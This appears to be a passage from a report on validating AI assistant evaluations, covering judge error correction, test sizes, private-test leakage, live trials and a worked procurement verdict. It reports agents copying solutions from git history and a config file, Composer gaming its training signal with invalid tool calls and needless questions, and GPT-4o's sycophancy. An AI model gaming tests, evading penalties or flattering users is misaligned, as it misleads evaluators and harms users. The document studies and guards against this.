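If four assistants each attempt 500 tasks and each review takes ten minutes, grading everything by hand takes about 333 hours. People can instead grade a random share, in shuffled order and without knowing which assistant did the work, and leave the rest to a model judge. The judge also grades the share that people graded, so the company can measure the judge's mistakes.

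*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two rates for this. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of acceptable work that the judge passes, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of unacceptable work that it fails. If the judge passes a share $p$ of all attempts, the estimated share of acceptable work is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and passes 76% of assistant A's work, A's estimated true success rate is $0.56/0.70$, or 80%.

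The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Uncorrected verdicts also multiply the real difference between assistants by $J$, so a judge with a $J$ of 0.7 makes a ten-point lead look like seven. Claude Opus 4.7 had a $J$ of 0.51 on UXBench, where it recognised liked replies much more often than disliked ones, and this would roughly halve the lead. People need to grade roughly 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable attempts to measure a $J$ of 0.7 to within about 0.1.

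The judge's error rates on one assistant's work may not hold for another's. Suppose assistant B writes more confidently, and the judge catches only half of its unacceptable work. B does 75% of the tasks acceptably, but the judge passes 80%, and correcting that figure with A's rates gives 86%. B then appears to beat A, although it is five points worse.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using the same correction for both models led to a confident result in favour of the wrong one. People therefore need to grade some work from each assistant.

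### Why shared tasks make comparisons cheaper

Suppose one model's true pass rate is 80% and another's is 75%, and each attempts its own random sample of tasks. The number of tasks each model needs is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A-p_B)^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.16 + 0.1875}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090.$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally good. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%.

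Part of the luck in this comparison comes from one model drawing easier tasks than the other. That luck disappears when both attempt the same tasks. Tasks that both pass or both fail then give no information about which model is better, so the uncertainty depends on $d$, the share of tasks that exactly one of them passes:

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{d - (p_A-p_B)^2}{(p_A-p_B)^2}.$$

If the models' results were unrelated, $d$ would be $0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.75$, or 35%, and sharing tasks would save nothing. In practice, models tend to find the same tasks hard:

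| Share of tasks that only one model passes | Shared tasks needed to tell 80% from 75% |
|---|---|
| 35% (unrelated results) | 1,090 |
| 25% | 780 |
| 16% | 490 |
| 10% | 310 |

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models on SWE-bench Verified and other tests. As a rule of thumb, the variance of the difference on one task was about $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one model's pass rate. At a pass rate of 80%, this is 0.16, which gives about 500 shared tasks.

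Two versions of one system may disagree even less. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) found that one kind of change to a system altered whether its answer was correct on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. A release team whose old and new versions disagree on 5% of 500 shared tasks can reliably detect a change as small as 2.8 points. If the team used a separate set of 500 tasks for each version, the smallest change it could reliably detect would be about 7 points.

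A company with few suitable tasks can run each one several times. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example with 198 questions where collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller also warns against treating related questions as independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Ten bugs from the same part of the claims software could cause a similar problem.

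Checking one assistant against a fixed standard takes fewer tasks. The insurance company needs at least half of the fixes to be acceptable. If an assistant's true rate of acceptable fixes is 65%, about 85 independent tasks give an 80% chance of showing that it is above 50%.

### How private tests leak

Private code can still end up in training data. Cursor developed Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI, and *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses in a footnote that an earlier copy of Cursor's code accidentally went into the training data. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, so Cursor left that score out of its announcement.

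Testing a hosted model also sends every task to its developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer from storing the tasks or training on them, but the validator can't easily check that it complies. Tasks taken from assistant logs have already been through some developer's servers. The Grok 4.5 training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which covered programmers' interactions with agents. A private set should therefore include some tasks that no assistant has handled, such as bugs that programmers fixed by hand.

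Agents may also find the answers during the test. Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, describes a test the company Superconductor made from ten of its own code changes. In 49 of 339 attempts, agents retrieved the original solution from git history or GitHub, and in 32 of these they reused it directly. After Superconductor blocked access to both sources, the top-ranked agent fell to eighth. Superconductor sells tests of this kind, and ten tasks are too few to rank agents precisely, but the transcripts are strong evidence that agents copied solutions.

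Scores can reveal information about a test even if nobody sees its tasks. A developer who learns the exact score after every submission can tune a system to hidden tasks much as they would to public ones.

### Limits, rotation and retirement

The validator can slow this down by limiting each product to two submissions per release and reporting only whether the score reached the required level. The validator's staff need a limit too, because they can tune prompts to the test as easily as a developer can.

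Rotating test sets limits the damage from a leak. One arrangement uses three sets: one for daily development, one for decisions about releases, and a reserve that no system has attempted. When the second set is no longer reliable, the reserve replaces it. As with newly dated public tasks, running several assistants on both the old and new sets helps show whether lower scores on the new set come from harder tasks or from the assistants' familiarity with the old ones. Cursor refreshes its test every few months and had reached CursorBench 4.1 by the release of Grok 4.7.

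Tasks also go stale because assistants get better. Terminal-Bench retires a task once every class of model in the latest generation solves it five times out of five. Users can see from its version numbers when a change to the tasks or their environment makes new runs necessary. This retirement rule suits comparisons, since a task that every model passes can't show which of two models is better, but it makes scores misleading as a measure against a fixed standard. If an assistant passes 400 of 500 tasks and the benchmark's owner retires 100 of the ones it passes, the assistant's score falls from 80% to 75% with no change in ability. The insurance company should keep easy bugs in its set as long as its programmers still encounter them.

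### What outsiders can't check

Outside researchers found many of the flaws in SWE-bench and τ-bench because they could read the tasks and graders. Nobody outside Cursor can do the same for CursorBench. Jain reports that its rankings match developers' experience better than those of public benchmarks do, but only Cursor has the tasks and usage data needed to repeat that comparison. Epoch AI lists CursorBench results but takes them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent measurement.

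The owner of a private test may also have a stake in the result. SpaceX now controls both Cursor and Grok, according to IDC (2026), although Anthropic calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it offers all the major models alongside its own. A seller's private score deserves more trust if an independent auditor has inspected the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. The owner can also publish the number and types of tasks, the judge's error rates, and each set of tasks once it is retired.

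This is less of a problem for a buyer's own test, because the buyer loses money if the test is wrong. A regulator may need to justify its decision to people who can't see the tasks, so secrecy is a bigger drawback for it.

### Trying a system on live requests

In shadow running, a new system receives copies of real requests while users see only the old system's answers. An agent tested this way must not be able to send messages or change real records. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software upgrades for embodied agents, such as robots. Isolated tests found 60% of the faults detected before activation, and shadow running found the other 40%, including problems with repeated retries that appeared only under live timing.

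OpenAI also tests new models on past conversations. It removes the old model's reply, has the new model write another, and counts the problems. The Decoder reports that OpenAI tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations, and that for GPT-5.4 it finalized its forecasts before looking at real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when the rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The method regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded.

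A staged release starts with a few users and expands if results stay within agreed limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Small stages can miss rare failures. By the rule of three, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions takes about 3,000 sessions to detect reliably. Ten programmers who each start 20 sessions a day would reach that number in 15 working days.

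### Randomised comparisons in use

A randomised comparison, or A/B test, assigns people or conversations to different versions by chance. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports several on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with more than 15,000 users in all. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users rated it 7.8% lower.

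Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, and the people who rate may differ from those who don't. The researchers trained a model to predict the missing ratings from clues such as the user's tone, and they report that this narrowed their confidence intervals by about 40%. But the model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings, which should narrow an interval by about 4%, so the reported 40% is hard to explain.

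The insurance company has too few programmers to detect small differences this way. Telling a 10% complaint rate from a 15% one takes about 680 requests for each version, and more if a few people make most of the requests.

Complaint rates also miss people who give up. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83% of conversations ended immediately after the assistant responded badly to the complaint. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe another measure, Cursor's "Keep Rate", which is the share of an agent's code still in the project after a set time. Cursor also has a language model read the user's next message, because a request for the next feature suggests success and a pasted error report suggests failure. Code can survive because nobody has looked at it, so a high Keep Rate is better evidence when reviewers have also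 checked a sample.

These signals can be gamed as well. Cursor trains its Composer model on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two tricks the model learned. Cursor originally left out attempts with invalid tool calls from the training data, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second trick when the share of responses with edits fell.

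### When users approved of a worse model

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The offline tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It chose to launch because of the users' positive reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call". The release finished on April 25. By April 27 OpenAI could see the model was behaving badly, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

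OpenAI said early on that several changes had together weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users gave a thumbs-up. The A/B test also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it partly measured what the training had rewarded. Adding more users to the test would have made the result more precise but wouldn't have fixed this, because someone about to make a bad decision can still approve of a flattering reply.

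A validator who relies on user ratings therefore needs another measure that the developer didn't train on. The validator could give the assistant the same dispute from each side to see whether it agrees with whoever is asking, or ask users a week later whether the advice worked. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good. The insurance company could likewise decide, before its trial starts, which findings from its maintainers would stop the purchase, however much the programmers like the assistant.

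### Public, private and live evidence compared

| | Public benchmark | Private test set | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to gaming | Low once answers are public or developers train for the format | Higher while tasks stay secret and feedback is limited | Hard to memorise, but a system can learn to please users or avoid what the company measures |
| Realism | Varies; instructions are often unusually complete | High for the owner's work, though usually without a real user replying | Highest, but only for the people and requests in the trial |
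| Cost | Low, because others have built the tasks | Staff time to write, grade and replace tasks | Many users, weeks of waiting, and harm from any failures |
| Openness | Anyone can inspect the tasks and repeat the test | Only the owner and chosen auditors can | Usually only the company that holds the logs can |

It makes sense to run the least expensive checks first. Public scores can narrow a long list to a few candidates, a private set can choose between them, and a small live trial can test the one that remains. If the assistant could do damage, shadow running should come before the live trial, because no user depends on the assistant's answers during a shadow run.

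## Reaching and reporting a verdict: a worked case

A validator who has run these checks still has to turn the results into a decision. The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers. A property-management firm wants an assistant for everyday office requests, such as updating a spreadsheet, drafting a letter or arranging a repair visit. A vendor reports that its assistant scored 80% on a public benchmark of 500 office tasks. Before looking any further, the firm writes down the claim it needs to test: *the assistant, as sold, will handle at least half of our staff's office requests well enough that the person who asked can use the result without redoing it.*

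### From 80% to 50%

The vendor hands over its transcripts. Reviewers check a random 100 of the 400 passes and find that 15 were unearned. In some of these the agent had opened a file containing the answer, and in others the grader had overlooked missing work. They also check 50 of the 100 failures and find that 10 were correct. The corrected score, calculated as in the audit of graders, is

$$c = 0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.68 + 0.04 = 0.72.$$

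If the reviewers noticed only four in five unearned passes, the true share is nearly 19% and the corrected score is 69%.

Correct work can still be unusable. A letter may have all the facts right but take a tone the firm would never use with a tenant. Office managers therefore review 60 of the correct results and accept 42, or 70%. Multiplying the two rates ($0.72 \times 0.70$) shows that the managers would accept the assistant's work on about 50% of the benchmark's tasks.

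That is exactly the level the firm needs, so the margin of error matters. For the corrected score, with $p$ the pass rate on $N$ tasks, $u$ the share of $n_1$ sampled passes that were unearned, and $v$ the share of $n_2$ sampled failures that were correct, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{(1-u-v)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + p^2\,\frac{u(1-u)}{n_1} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{v(1-v)}{n_2}} \approx 0.033.$$

The first term allows for luck in which 500 tasks the benchmark happens to contain. The 72% could therefore be anywhere from about 66% to 78%. The acceptance rate has a standard error of about 0.059. When two independent estimates are multiplied, the squares of their relative errors add:

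$$0.504 \times \sqrt{\left(\frac{0.033}{0.72}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{0.059}{0.70}\right)^2} \approx 0.048.$$

The result is 50%, with a range of about 41% to 60%. Roughly three-quarters of the variance comes from the acceptance rate, which is based on only 60 judgements. More reviews by managers would narrow the range faster than more checks of the grader.

### When the rates can be multiplied

Multiplying 72% by 70% is valid only if the 70% applies to the same work as the 72%. The firm ensured this by drawing the 60 results from the correct work in proportion, with 57 from the earned passes and 3 from the wrongly failed attempts. The product is then the share of tasks done both correctly and acceptably, even if managers are stricter about some kinds of task than others.

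Suppose the managers had instead judged 30 correct results from easy tasks and 30 from hard ones. The assistant does 94% of the easy half correctly and 50% of the hard half, which averages 72%. Managers accept 90% of the correct easy work and 50% of the correct hard work, which averages 70%. The true share of acceptable work is

$$0.5 \times 0.94 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 0.55,$$

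not 50%. Multiplying the averages assumes that correctness and acceptance are independent across tasks, and here they rise and fall together. If managers had been harder to please on the easy tasks, with the two acceptance rates swapped, the true share would be 46%. The same problem arises when a buyer borrows an acceptance rate from somebody else's study. METR's maintainers, for example, were reviewing code, and their acceptance rate can't stand in for an office manager's.

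### How the mix of requests changes the result

The 50% figure also rests on the assumption that the firm's requests resemble the benchmark's tasks. Sorting the requests and tasks into three types shows how much a mismatch could matter. An accounts office is included for comparison.

| Type of request | Correct and acceptable | Share of benchmark | Share of the firm's requests | Share in an accounts office |
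|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 60% | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| Letters and documents | 48% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Scheduling and arranging | 30% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| **Weighted result** | | **50%** | **41%** | **55%** |

Half the firm's requests are for scheduling, where the assistant is weakest, so the firm should expect a success rate of about 41%. The accounts office could expect about 55% from the same product and the same audit. The managers' 60 judgements leave only a few for each type of request, so some of the rates could be off by 20 points or more. The firm can still use them to see which way its own result is likely to differ, and that scheduling is the type to test next.

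### When a private test disagrees

The firm then draws 60 recent requests at random from its records and gives them to the assistant. Staff accept 22 of the results, or 37%, and the true rate could plausibly be between 26% and 49%.

The gap between this test's 37% and the adjusted benchmark figure of 50% isn't firm evidence of a conflict, because chance alone could produce a gap of about 15 points. The mix of requests also explains most of the gap. Staff accepted 7 of 12 spreadsheet requests, 8 of 18 document requests and 7 of 30 scheduling requests, close to the benchmark's rates for each type. After reweighting for the mix, the gap is less than five points.

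The adjusted figure and the private test measure performance on different tasks, the benchmark's and the firm's respectively, so an average of the two results would not measure performance on either set. Weighted toward the more precise result, that average would be about 45%.

For a claim about its own requests, the firm should believe the private test, provided the test was fair. The adjusted figure depends on several estimates, and an error in any of them carries over into the result. But if a manager chose the 60 requests, or the assistant had no access to the calendar that staff use, the private test's 37% could be further from the truth than the adjusted 50%. A private result well above the adjusted figure is also suspect, since staff may have picked requests they expected to go well. If both tests were sound and still disagreed by 25 points, the firm would read the failed attempts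 from each before deciding, because a gap that large probably has a cause it can find, such as vague requests or missing permissions.

### Four verdicts

Each verdict applies only to the claim that the buyer wrote down.

| Verdict | Findings that lead to it | What the score is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | The whole range after corrections is above the required level, the tasks match the use, and any private test agrees | The decision the claim was written for |
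| Supports only a ranking | The level is unreliable, but the systems had the same harness, access and similar preparation, and the lead survives correction | Choosing which products to test further |
| Supports a narrower claim | The evidence is sound for some tasks or conditions but not for the rest | A limited purchase or trial |
| No weight | The agent could set its own grade and nobody can see the transcripts, or the vendor won't identify what it tested | Nothing, until someone runs the test again |

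Ranking assistants requires correcting each one's score separately. Suppose a rival scores 76% on the same benchmark, with 5% of its passes unearned and, as before, 20% of its failures actually correct. Its corrected score is $0.76 \times 0.95 + 0.24 \times 0.2$, or 77%, which puts it ahead of the assistant that had led by four points. Unearned passes have little effect on a ranking when every system has about the same share of them, but audits of real models have found very different shares.

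"No weight" is a verdict on the evidence, so the assistant may still be excellent. Finding a flaw shouldn't automatically lead to that verdict. The 15 unearned passes were a serious problem, but the reviewers could count them and correct for them because the vendor had shared the transcripts.

The benchmark supports the narrower claim that the assistant correctly completes about 72% of tasks like the benchmark's, and even the bottom of the range is well above half. The claim the firm wrote down fails, because the share of usable results in the private test was below 50%. Spreadsheets look more promising, but 7 out of 12 is too little evidence for a purchase.

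### What to check in a day, a week or a month

A day's work can justify giving the score no weight but can't establish that the score supports a claim, so a validator with one day looks for reasons to disregard it. The first check is whether the product on sale matches the one the vendor tested, including the model version, scaffold, effort setting and internet access. The next is whether the grader passes an empty agent or fails the reference solution. The validator can also search the task files for answers, since NIST found that agents had discovered a Cybench solution accidentally left in a configuration file. The rest of the day can be spent reading 20 random passes and comparing 50 of the buyer's requests with the benchmark's tasks. If 15% of passes are unearned, a random sample of 20 has about a 4% chance ($0.85^{20}$) of containing none.

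A week is enough for the audit in this case. Two people each judge all 150 attempts at ten minutes per attempt, which takes 50 hours in total, and the managers' 60 reviews take another ten hours. If the transcripts show copying, the benchmark should be rerun in a sealed harness before anyone reads further.

A buyer with only a week might do better to skip most of that audit and test the product on 60 of its own requests. It can find out whether the product will help its staff without first working out how far to trust the vendor's 80%. An outside evaluator or a regulator who has to judge the published score doesn't have this option.

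With a month, the validator can do both, add tasks newer than the model, run each task five times, and finish with a small live trial. The private test should start in the first week, since collecting requests and agreeing on acceptance criteria usually take longer than running the assistant.

### Accepting a conclusion but not the evidence

A validator may agree with a claim but reject the argument for it. METR has done this with the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In one section of the August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, is low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk is low, but they called the report "far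 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A verdict that depends on limited capabilities needs a new review whenever a much more capable model arrives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists related limitations of its own, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

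METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May about an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

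The property-management firm could have been in the same position. If the assistant had scored 65% on the firm's private test and the vendor had refused to share transcripts, the firm could have bought it and still given the 80% no weight. The firm's report should separate its decision to buy from its judgement of the benchmark, because the next buyer may otherwise take the purchase as a sign that the benchmark is sound.

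METR also discloses the terms of its review. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A later review had much more access, but its published result was less open. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss,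 so readers know roughly how much of the reasoning is missing, though they still can't check it.

### What to disclose

Official guidance on reporting benchmark results is new and mostly voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, which the agency issued as an initial public draft in January 2026 and opened for comment until the end of March. The draft is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, though NIST also wants it to help people who buy AI systems. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, and it asked for comments on when other methods are more useful.

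Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with research on the reliability of agents. In AI 800-3, a companion to AI 800-2, NIST used results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show that a more detailed statistical model often measures statistical uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives detailed guidance but leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. It refers evaluators of agents to AI 800-2 and other sources for advice on reliability, scaffolds and sandboxes.

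The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which contains the provisions on evaluation, covers only models that pose systemic risk. Developers who sign that chapter commit to drawing out a model's full abilities and to running evaluations that are scientifically rigorous, meaning internally valid, applicable beyond the test, and reproducible. They report the results to the EU's AI Office, so the reports don't help a buyer much. A company that builds an office assistant on someone else's model may have no such duties, so the buyer has to ask for the same information in its contract.

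The three parts of AI 800-2 also suggest an order for the firm's own report: the claim and why this benchmark was relevant to it, then the exact product and test conditions, then the results with their uncertainty. The transcripts, the reviewers' instructions and their disagreements can go in an appendix. The verdict itself can be short:

> *The vendor's score of 80% does not support our claim that the assistant will handle at least half of our office requests. After we corrected for unearned passes and wrongly failed work, it did 72% of the benchmark's tasks correctly (range 66% to 78%). Our managers would have accepted about 50% of the results (41% to 60%). On 60 of our own requests, chosen at random, staff accepted 22, or 37% (26% to 49%). Half of those requests involved scheduling, where the assistant did worst. We recommend no purchase now, and a further test on spreadsheet requests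 only. We ran each of our requests once, did not test requests involving tenants' bank details, and had the vendor's transcripts but not its training records. This verdict applies to the version we tested and lapses when the vendor changes the model.*
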